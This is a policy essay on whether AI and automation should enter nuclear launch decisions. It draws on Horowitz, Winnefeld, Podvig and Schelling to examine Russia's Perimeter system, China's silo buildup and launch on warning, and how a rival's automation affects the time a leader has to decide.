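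Horowitz thinks American confidence may be one reason senior officials in Washington have shown little enthusiasm for AI in the core of the nuclear system. He expects countries that see themselves as highly vulnerable, "such as North Korea or even Pakistan", to be more tempted by automation. He explains Russian interest in uncrewed submarines and bombers differently. Russia considers its conventional forces weaker than America's, so it may have to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war.

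Statements about bombers allow a rough comparison between the United States and Russia. In 2016 General Robin Rand, then head of the US Air Force's nuclear command, said that he expected the new B-21 to carry a crew and that he liked having a "man in the loop", particularly for nuclear missions. In 2012 a Russian air force general had said that Russia could field an uncrewed nuclear bomber in the 2040s. The contrast fits the prediction, but a remark about the 2040s is weak evidence, and the two countries differ in much besides their confidence that their forces would survive an attack. Automating the delivery of a weapon is also different from automating the decision to use it.

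Horowitz does not claim to have tested the idea. He writes that there is "only nascent evidence, at best" about how militaries will bring AI into their nuclear systems, and he calls the effect of second-strike confidence an empirical question for the years ahead. For now, the prediction rests on the reasoning about missed attacks and a few cases that his theory can explain after the fact.

If Horowitz is right, a rival can still push a state towards dangerous automation by threatening its weapons or command links, but the rival's own automation matters only if it adds to that threat. In a footnote, he suggests that larger arsenals or more sophisticated launchers might reduce the need for dangerous uses of AI. A treaty that kept a weak state's arsenal small could therefore make automation more attractive to it. He also expects states that doubt their second-strike capability to be less willing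 to promise human control over launch, since they may think an automatic trigger is worth the risk. If so, an agreement on human control would be easiest to reach among states with secure forces, which have the least reason to automate launch.

### A reply that can wait

If a state can safely wait, its procedures should let it. James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who had commanded NORAD and served as vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, proposed a way to do this in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (2019). He objected that American planning gives the president two choices in the few minutes after a warning, to launch at once or to do nothing. Having watched many exercises, he thought the president would very likely be uncertain. An uncertain president might fail to answer a real attack, or might respond to a false warning by launching missiles that cannot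 be recalled.

His alternative, which he called "decide under attack", separates the order from the launch. The president would order a response straight away, while still alive and able to communicate with the forces. Submarines, any surviving silo missiles, and bombers that had taken off immediately would carry it out a few hours later. If the alarm proved false, no warheads would have landed, the command system would still be working, and the president would cancel the order. If the attack was real, the response would go ahead even if the president had been killed and the command system destroyed.

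| | Launch at once | Do nothing | Order a delayed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The attack is real** | The United States retaliates | There may be no reply if the president dies | The United States retaliates hours later |
| **The alarm is false** | Nuclear war begins by mistake | A close call | The president cancels the order |

A president who survived a real attack could also change the response as he learned more. He could still launch at once if he was certain, and Winnefeld would keep the silo missiles partly for that purpose.

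In a real attack, the delay would mean losing most of the silo missiles, which would still be in the ground when the warheads arrived. The state would also lose the chance to hit the attacker's remaining forces quickly. Winnefeld also accepted the danger that a response the president ordered after a false warning would go ahead because nobody could cancel it. This could happen if, after the order, the whole command system failed in peacetime, or the president was incapacitated and no successor was at hand.

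He called the odds of this coincidence minuscule, which would be right if the events were independent. But he also named a cyber attack as a possible source of a false warning, and an intruder who could fake an attack might also be able to block the cancellation. The delay would help here too, because officers would have hours to notice the fault and find another way to send a message.

He argued that bombers, whose pilots can turn back, are not enough to give the president this choice, because they are a small part of the force and rarely on alert, and nothing guarantees that they will survive or stay in contact.

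Winnefeld's proposal gives the United States much of what Lowther and McGiffin want from their automatic mode, a reply that the president's death cannot stop. Winnefeld wanted adversaries to know about the option for that reason. He contrasted it with Russia's dead hand because the president would remain in control. During the delay, though, silence from the country's leaders would lead to a launch, as it would with the dead hand. Winnefeld's plan differs from an automatic system because a person has considered the particular warning and ordered a response to it.

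The plan works only if the president is alive, connected and aware of a possible attack long enough to give the order. A submarine-launched missile that arrives too soon, or a cruise missile that nobody detects, could kill the president first. Delay solves the problem of a president who is unsure whether an attack is real, but a state that fears losing its president without warning needs another safeguard, such as successors with authority to order a launch or Britain's sealed letters.

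### Why leaders would keep the decision

Even a frightened state has a reason not to automate launch decisions. Leaders generally want to keep their options open in a conflict, and Horowitz thinks that many warnings about AI and nuclear war overlook this. A leader who lets a machine choose the response gives up those options when he would most want them. Militaries also want weapons that work and that they fully control. Horowitz therefore doubts that even a state that fears decapitation would fully automate early warning, although under his theory such a state would feel the strongest pull to do so.

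Peter W. Singer, a writer on war and technology, goes further in AI Frontiers, arguing that politicians trust their own judgement too much to give away the most important decision of their lives, and that an elected leader who proposed it would lose office. He cites a poll in which only 3 per cent of Americans thought people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time". He thinks Biden and Xi easily agreed on human control because neither would have considered anything else.

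Singer thinks authoritarian rulers are even less likely to delegate. China's "Chairman Responsibility System" reserves the authority to launch nuclear weapons for the chairman of the Central Military Commission, Xi. A study of more than 9,000 requests for proposals on AI published by the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions. The study is useful evidence of what the military buys openly, but a secret project on nuclear command would be unlikely to appear in those requests.

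The argument from self-interest is strong where a machine would overrule a living leader. It is weaker where the leader expects to be dead or cut off, because arranging a response for that case gives up no power he could still use. Soviet leaders arranged such a response with Perimeter. Horowitz and colleagues cite former Soviet officers who said the system would have passed authority to duty officers in a bunker after leaders had activated it in a crisis. People would still have made the final decision, but Soviet leaders were evidently willing to hand it over in advance. Lowther and McGiffin could also reply that a president who picks his responses in peacetime is using his judgement early. Singer's argument applies least to warning and advice, where nobody asks a leader to surrender a decision.

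### Safe weapons, vulnerable orders

Survivable weapons do not guarantee that a state can order their use. Winnefeld thinks that even a small nuclear strike could threaten the command system, and that if the president died before acting, getting a usable decision from a successor would be very hard. In the calculation above, *M* could therefore be large even for a country whose submarines are perfectly safe. Lowther worries about the "thin line" of communications for the same reason, so he could accept Wohlstetter's whole definition and still want automation.

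Those who favour waiting can reply that this is a reason to protect the launch order or automate its transmission, neither of which requires a machine to choose the response. The United States had separated these steps by 1968, when, by Blair's account, Strategic Air Command began using a system to send launch orders to the forces. A person had to start it, but once started it could deliver the message even if an attack then destroyed the command centres. Horowitz and colleagues suggest modern equivalents, such as long-endurance drones that stand in for lost satellites and networks that repair themselves after jamming or damage. These would not speed up the president's decision.

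The reply holds only if the communication links, or enough people with launch authority, would survive an attack. If they would not, the state has a weaker second strike than its number of submarines suggests, and the theory itself predicts that such a state will be tempted to adopt riskier automation.

### When confidence is mistaken

A government can overestimate or underestimate its own safety. Wohlstetter was originally criticizing overconfidence, and in a follow-up article in Air & Space Forces Magazine he wrote that a guaranteed second strike was neither automatic nor easy. A state that wrongly believes its forces are safe will be calm and slow, as Horowitz predicts, but an opponent who knows they are vulnerable may be tempted to attack. The argument for staying slow applies only to a secure state, so a government that has stopped checking whether it is secure cannot rely on it.

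Horowitz and colleagues warn that leaders who come to believe that a rival's automation threatens their deterrent may raise alert levels or delegate launch authority, even if the belief is false. A nuclear-security specialist at RAND similarly feared, in an article published by the World Economic Forum (2018), that people may have "itchier trigger fingers" if AI makes them think they will lose by hesitating, even though humans are still formally in control.

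The Soviet Union's thousands of nuclear weapons were not enough to make its leaders feel secure in the early 1980s, and their own software added to their fear. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, had built a computer program called VRYAN to track the balance of forces and calculate when the leadership would need to strike first to stop the United States from gaining decisive superiority. Intelligence officers tended to send in reports that agreed with what the leaders already feared, and the program's calculations from those reports reinforced the fear. In 1983, Moscow allegedly put forces on higher readiness in case a NATO exercise called Able Archer was cover for an attack.

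One argument for staying slow is that deterrence does not require certain retaliation. Horowitz and colleagues point out that an attacker who missed a single weapon could lose a city, so even a low probability of retaliation might deter him. They also doubt that AI will soon let anyone track a whole submarine fleet. An attacker would have to find every boat, track each one until a weapon reached it, and probably strike them all at nearly the same time. On this view, a government can lose some confidence in its forces and still have no good reason to speed up. But the argument is about how a cautious attacker should think, and it may not calm a defender who suspects that the attacker is reckless. It also comes close to the "Minimum Deterrence" theory, which Wohlstetter criticised for making a second strike sound easy.

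Another danger is overconfidence in the software. Horowitz describes a cycle in which users overrate a new technology at first, distrust it after it disappoints them, and only later judge it accurately. He thinks the early period is the most dangerous for nuclear stability. Even a state with excellent submarines can go through this cycle. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews operating Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft. The crews had the final decision on firing, but they trusted a radar system that was wrong. Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question".

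The Patriot unit was not nuclear, but it belonged to the country that Horowitz uses as his example of second-strike confidence. Secure nuclear weapons had not made that country's soldiers cautious about software. But they would change the consequences of a similar mistake in nuclear warning. The Patriot crews had to act before the supposed missile reached its target. A president whose forces can survive an attack has hours in which someone may discover the error, if he chooses to wait.

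### Whether the regime matters more

Horowitz himself raises the possibility that a state's type of government explains its choice to automate better than the survivability of its weapons does. Autocrats often distrust their own officers, and many promote for loyalty because they fear a coup. Such a ruler might worry that soldiers would disobey an order to use nuclear weapons. Software would put fewer people between him and the launch, so he might accept a risky system even if no foreign attack could disarm him. Neither a rival's automation nor its ability to strike would then be the main cause of his decision.

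This is compatible with Singer's view that autocrats will hold on to the decision more tightly than anyone, though the two seem to conflict. A ruler who distrusts his officers has a reason to automate the transmission of his order and the work of the crews who carry it out, because then nobody can refuse. He has no such reason to let a machine choose the response, since that would take the decision away from him too. Regime type could therefore explain why a state has fewer people in its launch system, but it is a poor explanation for why a state would let a machine decide whether to fire.

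North Korea is a poor test of whether vulnerability or distrust of soldiers matters more, because it is an autocracy and, on Horowitz's account, highly vulnerable, so either explanation predicts that it will be tempted to automate. An autocracy whose forces are becoming harder to destroy is a better test. If confidence in a second strike matters more, the state's interest in risky automation should fall as its arsenal becomes safer. If distrust of soldiers matters more, a larger arsenal may make little difference, or may even increase the worry, since more weapons need more crews. China could provide this test because it has an authoritarian government and a rapidly growing nuclear force.

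## What Russia and China have automated, and why

The claim that a rival's automation forces a state to automate rests mostly on two developments, Russia's Perimeter system and China's growing missile force. Outsiders know Perimeter in some detail, but they disagree about whether a person still gives the final order. They know a good deal about China's missiles but almost nothing about the software behind them.

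Perimeter has been publicly known since 1993, when Bruce Blair described it in the American press. Many of the details come from Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet rocket forces and General Staff. According to his interview with Wired magazine, summarised in IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, the system entered service in 1985.

### From a warning to an order

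Pavel Podvig, a researcher who has tracked Russian nuclear forces for decades, thinks the nickname "dead hand" runs two things together. Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, applies it to a general method for retaliating after the loss of the leadership, which the Soviet Union developed and Russia by all indications still uses. Perimeter is only one communication system within that method. It consists of command missiles, which carry radio equipment and transmit the launch order as they fly over the country. Combining his account with other descriptions gives this sequence:

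| Step | What happens | Who or what acts |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Satellites and radars report an incoming attack | Sensors and software, with officers assessing the result |
| Preliminary command | The leadership enables the command posts to transmit a launch order | The leaders |
| Waiting | Reserve command posts wait for the order itself | Duty crews |
| Conditions | Contact with the leadership fails, and sensors confirm an attack, for instance by detecting nuclear explosions on Russian soil | Sensors and communications equipment |
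| Order | A reserve post issues the launch order | A duty officer, or possibly the equipment |
| Broadcast | Command missiles take off and transmit the order and the codes | Machines |
| Launch | Surviving silo missiles fire without their crews; later versions also reach mobile launchers, submarines and bombers | Machines, at least in the silos |

Podvig says that leaders would normally issue the preliminary command, which switches the system on, only after the warning system had detected missiles, whereas popular accounts have them issue it when a crisis begins. In his account, the reserve posts could do nothing during a crisis in which nobody had fired.

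A false warning cannot meet all these conditions. Leaders who believed it might issue the preliminary command, but the crew would still need to lose contact with them and detect nuclear explosions. The procedure therefore suits a state that plans to absorb an attack before retaliating, which Podvig writes was the main Soviet plan from the early 1970s. Much like Lowther and McGiffin, Digi24's Romanian report *Obiectul 1335 de sub Muntele Apocalipsei* says that handing the decision to a protected bunker was meant to help Soviet leaders stay calm when a warning might be false.

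Podvig doesn't mention any check on the size of the attack, so once the leaders had issued the preliminary command, a single explosion during a breakdown in communications might still satisfy the conditions.

### Whether a person turns the key

Soviet planners considered at least two systems that could launch missiles without a final human order. An internal Communist Party document from 1985 discussed a fully automatic system that senior officials could activate in advance during a crisis, and criticized the lack of attention to the proposal. The other system was an early design for Perimeter, in which command missiles would launch automatically unless a stop order arrived within a set period. According to The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026), which draws on Podvig's earlier work, planners abandoned this design because they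 might not have been able to stop the process once it had begun. In the version they deployed, the missiles launch only on a human order from a central or reserve command post. Former Soviet officers cited by Horowitz and colleagues also said that the decision would pass to people.

Victor Khalin, a retired major general who helped upgrade one of the reserve command posts after 2005, gives the best reason to doubt this. In 2026 he wrote that the post had the "technical capability to carry out an automatic retaliatory strike". He has also written that it can work in both "automated" and "automatic" modes. Russian engineers call equipment "automated" if it assists an operator and "automatic" if it works without one.

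Podvig replies that the automatic capability is not entirely new and existed in the 1980s. This seems to contradict his 2006 statement that Perimeter "did not and does not have an 'automatic response'". Both statements can be true if the earlier one was about the command missiles and the later one is about the command posts, whose equipment could presumably issue the order if set to do so. Khalin's claim is also about what the equipment can do. Neither he nor the journalists who found his articles have shown that Russia runs the post in automatic mode, and the 1985 document shows that the Soviet Union did not at that time.

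Podvig doubts that having a person at this point in the chain matters much. The order follows from conditions that someone set beforehand, whether an officer deep inside a mountain sees a red light and turns a key or the signal goes straight to the key's circuit.

He is right if the officer knows only what the panel displays, but a person who knows more can contribute much more. Yarynich's book describes how the command centre of the Soviet rocket forces once issued a preliminary command by mistake. One missile division followed the procedure and raised its readiness, while the others, whose officers could compare the order with their general knowledge of the situation, recognised the error. A crew that had lost contact with the country's leaders would have much less to compare an order with, so keeping a person at this step is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. But the officer might still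 notice, for example, that one telephone line was working.

Podvig worries more about the earlier steps. Software already helps assess the warning data, and in Russia that assessment leads to the preliminary command. He argues that the officers at this stage may make no difference if they simply accept what the system reports. He makes the same criticism of how the United States assesses warnings.

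### The bunker in the Urals

On 26 September 2026 The Sunday Times, the Danish outlet Danwatch and the Dossier Center, an independent Russian investigative group, published evidence that Russia had rebuilt Object 1335, a reserve command post inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. For Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026), reporters collected more than two million Russian procurement documents from a public database.

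Major work on the site began in 2018, and purchases peaked in 2020 and 2021. Russia bought some 20,000 tonnes of steel, along with drilling machinery and filters against chemical, biological and radioactive contamination. The Insider reports that contractors used 361 kilometres of cable in 2020 alone. The documents mention at least 24 underground chambers, and the emergency exit is about 2.5 kilometres from the main one. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Bunker nucléaire de Poutine* (2026), Vladimir Putin told military commanders in 2020 that an "absolutely secure" site for controlling the strategic nuclear forces was nearly finished.

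The reporters concluded that Russia had revived a dormant system. Jeffrey Lewis, a nuclear specialist at Stanford University, told them this was the simplest explanation. Andy Weber, who oversaw nuclear defence programmes at the Pentagon under Barack Obama, agreed. Podvig accepts that Russia greatly upgraded the site but says nobody ever deactivated the system. The Dossier Center found his best evidence, a chronology on a poster about the history of the military unit that runs the site. The chronology begins with proposals in the late 1970s for a command post of "absolute" protection. Construction started in 1982 and, according to the poster, continues to this day.

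A unit's account of its own history is unlikely to dwell on idle years, so the poster alone does not settle the matter. In military publications, Khalin wrote in 2022 that crews were preparing to put Perimeter's automation equipment on experimental duty at the site, and a Colonel Andreyev wrote in 2025 that the site had gone on combat duty in 2023 after years of trials. A revived bunker would go through those stages, but so would a working one that was getting new equipment. One point in favor of Podvig's reading is that the bunker was only one of several reserve posts, some of them airborne, so the method of retaliation need not have lapsed even if the bunker was idle for years.

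If he is right, Russia has kept the same basic arrangement for about forty years and has recently made it harder to destroy, which would give the United States no new reason to automate. The purchases of steel and ventilation units are evidence of how well Russia has protected the post, but not of who controls the launch.

Russia has also been replacing its command missiles. The first were silo-based, and mobile versions called Gorn and Sirena followed. *Денят на Страшния съд* ("Judgement Day"), a Bulgarian report, says that a deputy defence minister announced a successor, Sirena-M, in 2019. Russia planned to bring a new generation of command missiles, based on the Yars intercontinental missile, into service by 2025. The new missiles update how the launch order is broadcast but do not by themselves change who gives it.

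### Few satellites and damaged radars

Russia keeps the option of launching its nuclear weapons before an incoming attack lands. According to *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), its strategic missiles in silos and on submarines remain ready to launch within minutes. The nuclear doctrine it published in 2024 allows it to use nuclear weapons once it has "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are on their way. The doctrine permits launch on warning but does not require it, and the data would have to come from a warning system whose condition is uncertain.

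Satellites that detect the heat of a launch are the fastest part of such a system. Podvig's website publishes estimates of how many Russian ones still work:

| Date | Early-warning satellites that Podvig thought were working |
|---|---|
| February 2015 | None |
| January 2024 | Four |
| March 2025 | Three |
| December 2025 | Perhaps one |
| January 2026 | Perhaps four |

The 2015 gap, recorded in Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Blog archive*, came between two generations of satellites. Russia launched the first of the new type, Tundra, that November and has launched six in all.

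The last two estimates show how hard it is to judge a military satellite from the ground. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2025) tracked how many times a day each satellite circled the Earth, because regular small corrections to that figure had been a good sign that the previous generation was working. By that measure, only one Tundra satellite lacked clear signs of failure by the end of 2025, and it too had apparently missed a correction. Other observers objected within days. Jonathan McDowell noted that the four newest satellites still reached the highest points of their orbits over roughly the same places on Earth. Scott Tilley found that all four had been drifting west together since about September, which looked planned, and he picked up radio signals consistent with normal operation. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2026) then conceded that the earlier verdict might have been premature,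 though Podvig still thought the orbits did not look healthy.

Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Early warning* estimates that four working satellites can watch all potential launch areas continuously, but that reliable detection would probably take the full planned set of ten.

Ground radars make up most of the system, but they cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon. In Blair's timetable for the United States, satellites report a launch after about one minute and radars begin to pick up the missiles after ten. If Russia's timings are similar, losing its satellites would shorten its warning of a half-hour flight by about nine minutes. Officers would also have no second kind of sensor to check the radars against. Faster software would not make up for either loss, because it would have no satellite data to work on.

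Ukrainian drones attacked the early-warning radar station at Armavir, in southern Russia, on 23 May 2024 and appear to have damaged both its radars. In August 2026 the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces reported that outsiders did not know whether they were working again, although its general list still describes them as operational. A strike was also reported on a radar at Orsk on 26 May 2024, but it is unclear whether it caused damage. The doctrine Russia issued later that year allows it to use nuclear weapons in response to attacks on critical infrastructure whose loss would disrupt its nuclear response.

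Podvig sees no cause for alarm in the loss of satellites, because Russia depends on them less than the United States does. This fits the rest of his account, since a command post that waits for explosions can work without satellites, although the preliminary command depends on some warning of the attack. Russia has automated launch much more thoroughly than its sensors would allow it to automate warning. Its equipment could not support a system that detects a launch and fires within moments, as a rival might fear.

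### An uncrewed torpedo

Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-powered and nuclear-armed underwater drone, automates a different task, delivery. It has no crew, and because radio signals travel poorly through seawater, it would have to steer itself for most of an ocean crossing. Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, told Congress in March 2026 that Russia had recently tested it. Nothing in his description suggests that the drone would decide whether to attack.

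Poseidon is also slow for a nuclear weapon. Even at 100 knots, much faster than any submarine, it would need more than a day to cover 5,000 kilometres. Russia could use it to retaliate in a way that missile defences cannot stop, but it gives no one a reason to respond to a warning within minutes.

### China's silos and launch on warning

Correll gave his evidence on China at the same hearing, and the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American research institute, has republished it. He said China had passed 600 deliverable nuclear warheads and would have more than 1,000 by 2030. Robert Kadlec, the Pentagon official responsible for nuclear policy, put the figure for 2020 in the low 200s. China is building 320 silos for solid-fuelled intercontinental missiles and up to 50 for an older liquid-fuelled type. It is also adding mobile launchers and has six missile submarines with up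 to 12 missiles each.

The silos matter most for the question of launch on warning. Solid-fuelled missiles need no fuelling before launch, so their crews can fire them quickly, and missiles in silos are the ones most worth firing early. But silos also make sense for a state that plans to wait out an attack before retaliating. An attacker that aimed two warheads at each of 370 silos would need 740, nearly half of the 1,550 deployed warheads that New START allowed the United States until the treaty expired in February 2026. If the attacker could not tell which silos held missiles, it would have to target the empty ones too.

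Stronger evidence for a change of plan comes from the Pentagon's annual reports to Congress on the Chinese military. Since at least 2021 they have described a move to launch on warning, which China calls "early warning counterstrike". The reports cite infrared satellites that can detect launches, ground radars that can track the missiles, and exercises in which Chinese missile units practise firing in response to a warning. Kristensen and colleagues caution that the US military tends to favour worst-case estimates, but the idea also appears in the 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a text from the Chinese military's own Academy of Military Science. It said that China could launch after confirming that enemy missiles were on their way and before they landed, and that this would be consistent with China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

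Nobody has shown publicly that AI plays a part in China's nuclear warning or launch decisions. Correll listed AI among the technologies "reshaping the character of war", but when discussing China's forces he spoke of missiles, submarines, bombers, jamming and anti-satellite weapons. The study of Chinese military procurement that Singer cites found no requests for AI in nuclear decisions. China must have automated some detection, as the United States did decades ago, because no one could spot a missile's heat in satellite data by eye in time to act. How far Chinese software goes beyond detection, into judging whether an attack is real or recommending a response, is unknown.

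The best-supported claim about China is that it is adopting launch on warning, a posture the United States added to its own war plan in the late 1970s. This posture puts pressure on every step after a warning, and a government might eventually use software to relieve it. But an officer with a telephone can carry out the posture, as American officers did.

### Motives

Accounts of Perimeter's origins describe a Soviet fear of losing the leadership, not a response to American automation. Yarynich stresses the Soviet belief that Ronald Reagan was not afraid to start a nuclear war. But the chronology of Object 1335 dates proposals for a bomb-proof reserve command post to 1975–80, before Reagan took office, so he cannot have prompted the first plans. American Pershing II missiles, which could accurately strike the western Soviet Union within minutes, did not arrive in West Germany until late 1983.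 Reagan and the missiles probably made the work more urgent, but the underlying fear that a surprise attack could kill the few people able to order a reply was older.

Russia still has reason to fear that a strike on its leaders could prevent it from retaliating. Kristensen and colleagues report that only three Russians are believed to hold the briefcases used to authorise a nuclear launch: the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. An order from Putin also needs the signature of one of the other two. This guards against a reckless order but makes the system easier to disable by killing those leaders. A reserve route for the order makes up for that weakness.

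Specialists broadly agree that the recent rebuilding is meant to protect Russia's command system from attack, but they disagree about whether paranoia drove it. Weber calls Putin very paranoid about decapitation. Podvig thinks paranoia has nothing to do with it, because any nuclear power needs a command system that can survive an attack. Tom Røseth, who teaches intelligence at a Norwegian military college, also sees the work as protection and points to the American bunker-busting bombs used against Iran. Those strikes came after purchases peaked, so they cannot have prompted the project, but the bombs had existed for years and Russian planners knew about them. None of the three describes the rebuilding as a response to American automation.

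For Poseidon, the main motive appears to be missile defence. According to Kristensen and colleagues, Russian leaders have long believed that American defences could one day stop a weakened Russian retaliation, and a torpedo would pass underneath those defences. Stein (2026), in *Taking LEO Off the Board*, argues that Moscow developed anti-satellite weapons for a related reason, to keep its deterrent credible, and that its plans for nuclear war include destroying American satellites at the outset. Fear is only part of the explanation. Starchak (2026), in *For Putin, Increasing Russia’s Nuclear Threat Matters More Than the Triad’s Modernization*, contends that Putin's main aim was to gain an advantage over the West, partly by strengthening the nuclear threat on every front. That explanation fits Poseidon, which Russia has advertised widely. It fits the bunker less well, because Russia kept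 the details of the work secret and a command post threatens no one until someone has attacked.

American officials attribute China's nuclear expansion to its ambitions. Kadlec told Congress that China's "clear" purpose was to create a shield behind which it could attack its neighbours, above all Taiwan, while deterring the United States from intervening. Chinese strategists have for years given a defensive reason, that accurate American weapons could destroy most of a small arsenal and missile defences could then stop the rest. Both explanations can be true, because a state that wants to deter intervention needs a force that would survive an intervention.

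China's nuclear buildup gives some evidence that the pressure behind its automation is counterforce rather than speed. It has built hundreds of new silos, which would be of little use to a government worried mainly about a rival's faster decisions. It has also built more weapons, of more kinds and in more places, as a government afraid of losing them would, and added warheads that could help overwhelm missile defences. Its warning satellites and radars also fit a fear of losing weapons, because they would allow silo missiles to launch before an attack destroyed them. American intercontinental missiles, meanwhile, take about as long to arrive as they did in the 1960s.

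China's own choices have also created some of the pressure. It once relied heavily on mobile launchers, which are harder to target than fixed silos. It has since added hundreds of silos, and it would lose the missiles in them if it waited during an attack, so it now has a stronger reason to fire on warning.

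## Whether a rival's automation shortens a state's own time to decide

China's new silos give Chinese leaders a reason to hurry. But the claim that rivals force one another to automate depends on a different assumption, that one state's speed leaves another less time to decide. A nuclear alert works differently from a gunfight or a trading floor, where the slower party loses, though such comparisons make the assumption easy to believe.

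### The clock

A leader who wants to fire before the incoming warheads land has this much time:

**decision time = missile flight time − time to detect and assess − time to transmit the order and launch**

In Blair's timetable, the first Russian warheads land about 27 minutes after launch. Detection, assessment and the president's briefing take 10 minutes, and naming an option, sending the order and firing the silo missiles take another 10. That leaves the president 7 minutes to decide. A missile from a submarine near the coast might land after 15 minutes, 5 minutes before the 20 minutes of other steps could be finished, so the silo missiles could not get away in time.

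Suppose Russia now gives its launch decision to a computer that takes one second. The American president still has 7 minutes, because the flight time depends on the missile and the distance, and the other two quantities depend on American sensors, officers and radios. He would also have 7 minutes if Russian leaders had argued for a week before attacking, since the formula does not include the rival's reaction speed.

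Counting decision time from launch leaves out earlier signs of an attack, such as leaders moving to bunkers. A rival that could fire without preparation might give fewer such signs. But Russia's silo missiles can already launch within minutes, so automation would remove little of that warning.

A state can give itself more time to decide by getting warning faster. The table compares that gain with the time it would gain by riding out an attack. The shortened assessment times and the six-hour wait are illustrative.

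| | Minutes to decide, land-based missile | Minutes to decide, submarine missile |
|---|---|---|
| Blair's timetable | 7 | −5 |
| Assessment and briefing cut from 10 minutes to 5 | 12 | 0 |
| Instant assessment and briefing | 17 | 5 |
| Riding out the attack and deciding six hours later | About 360 | About 360 |

The United States has made one large gain in warning time by adopting new sensors. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that radars gave about 15 minutes' warning of a Soviet missile attack in the early 1960s, and that the infrared satellites that followed gave 25 to 30. The satellites provided the extra time because they could detect the launch itself. Software can only shorten the delays that remain after a launch is detected.

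Even five more minutes to decide would be valuable, because people under time pressure fall back on quick intuitive judgement, as Horowitz notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 for the US Space Force. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile, so that operators can discard false tracks. Other programs could compare a plume's heat with records of earlier launches or spot a failing sensor. Agahi also warns that recognising a launch is different from knowing whether it is a threat, which depends on political circumstances that the software may have no information about.

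These tools would be just as useful to the United States if Russia and China kept people in charge of every step, because a rival's missiles make faster warning useful whether a person or a machine decides to fire them.

In 1960 Schelling pointed out that warning and survivability compete for the same money. Better warning gives a leader a little more time to decide whether to fire, while weapons that do not depend on warning let him postpone the decision. Such weapons also reassure the enemy that the leader will not fire in a panic.

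### Striking first out of fear

A rival's automation could also hurry a state indirectly, by frightening its leaders into attacking before any warning arrives. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) imagined a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each may shoot first because he fears that the other will shoot out of fear. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

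The calculation in the earlier section on survivable forces began with a warning on the screen. This one concerns a leader in a crisis who has had no warning and wonders whether to strike anyway. Let *a* be the cost to his country of striking first, *b* the cost of being struck, and *q* the chance that the rival will launch if he waits. Peace costs nothing. Striking first costs *a* for certain, while waiting costs *qb* on average, so striking first pays only if *qb* is greater than *a*, or

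***q* > *a*/*b***

Schelling's own test is more general. It compares the odds of an attack, *q*/(1 − *q*), with the cost of wrongly attacking divided by the cost of wrongly holding back. Here, wrongly attacking costs *a* and wrongly holding back costs *b* − *a*, the difference between being struck and having struck first. Rearranging *q*/(1 − *q*) > *a*/(*b* − *a*) gives the same rule. The simpler rule assumes that striking first costs the same whether or not the rival was about to launch. It would probably cost more if the rival was about to launch, because its forces would be on alert, so the simpler rule is too favourable to attacking.

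Two illustrative cases show how much depends on *a*:

- **The rival's forces are vulnerable.** A first strike would destroy most of them, so *a* = 40 and *b* = 100. Striking first pays if the leader thinks the chance of attack is above 40 per cent.
- **The rival's forces would survive.** The reply would be almost as bad as an attack out of the blue, so *a* = 95 and *b* = 100. Striking first pays only above 95 per cent.

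A state that protects its own weapons also raises *a* for its rival, giving the rival less reason to strike out of fear.

Automatic retaliation also raises *a*. Suppose an attacker loses 95 if the other side retaliates and nothing if it does not. If he thinks the chance of retaliation is 42 per cent, *a* is about 40. A dead hand that makes retaliation certain raises *a* to 95, and his threshold for striking first rises from 40 per cent to 95 per cent. On this reasoning, Perimeter gives American leaders less reason to attack in a crisis and makes Russian leaders less afraid of an attack. Schelling compared the problem to two distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him. By the same logic, a state can gain by weakening its own ability to surprise its enemy, or by paying for the enemy's alarm system.

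An automatic launcher that makes mistakes raises *q* as well. Suppose that in a crisis the chance of a Russian launch rises from 10 per cent to 30 because the launcher might misread an exercise. If the launcher has also raised *a* to 95, an American president still does better to wait, because his expected loss is 30 if he waits and 95 if he attacks. He is worse off than when the expected loss from waiting was 10, but hurrying would not improve his position.

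An automated launcher is dangerous when it raises *q* without raising *a*. For example, a rival might automate launch on warning for silos that an attacker expects to hit with missiles the rival's sensors would miss. If *a* stays at 40 per cent while *q*, the chance of a launch, rises to 45 per cent, striking first becomes the better choice. In this case an error-prone machine does shorten a state's time to decide, because the state's leaders may conclude that waiting for evidence is too dangerous.

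Random faults could hardly produce a probability of 45 per cent. A machine with a 0.1 per cent chance of a false launch in a year has about a 0.0003 per cent chance on any given day. To reach 45 per cent, leaders must believe that the rival intends to attack or that its machines are about to misread the crisis, and that belief could lead to war even if it is wrong.

Schelling also asked whether a small suspicion grows as each side worries about the other's worries. In his example, each side valued peace at 1, striking first at 0.5, being struck at −0.5, and a simultaneous attack at 0. He then gave each side a known chance of attacking irrationally. At 20 per cent each, waiting was worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so neither side attacked by choice. At 80 per cent each, both attacked. The fears did not compound, because they had no effect on either side's choice until the chance of irrational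 attack passed 50 per cent, when war became certain.

This is reassuring if leaders are calculating and know the odds. Schelling thought that nervous people would behave differently, because each person's nervousness makes the other more nervous. A government also cannot check the error rate of a rival's secret software.

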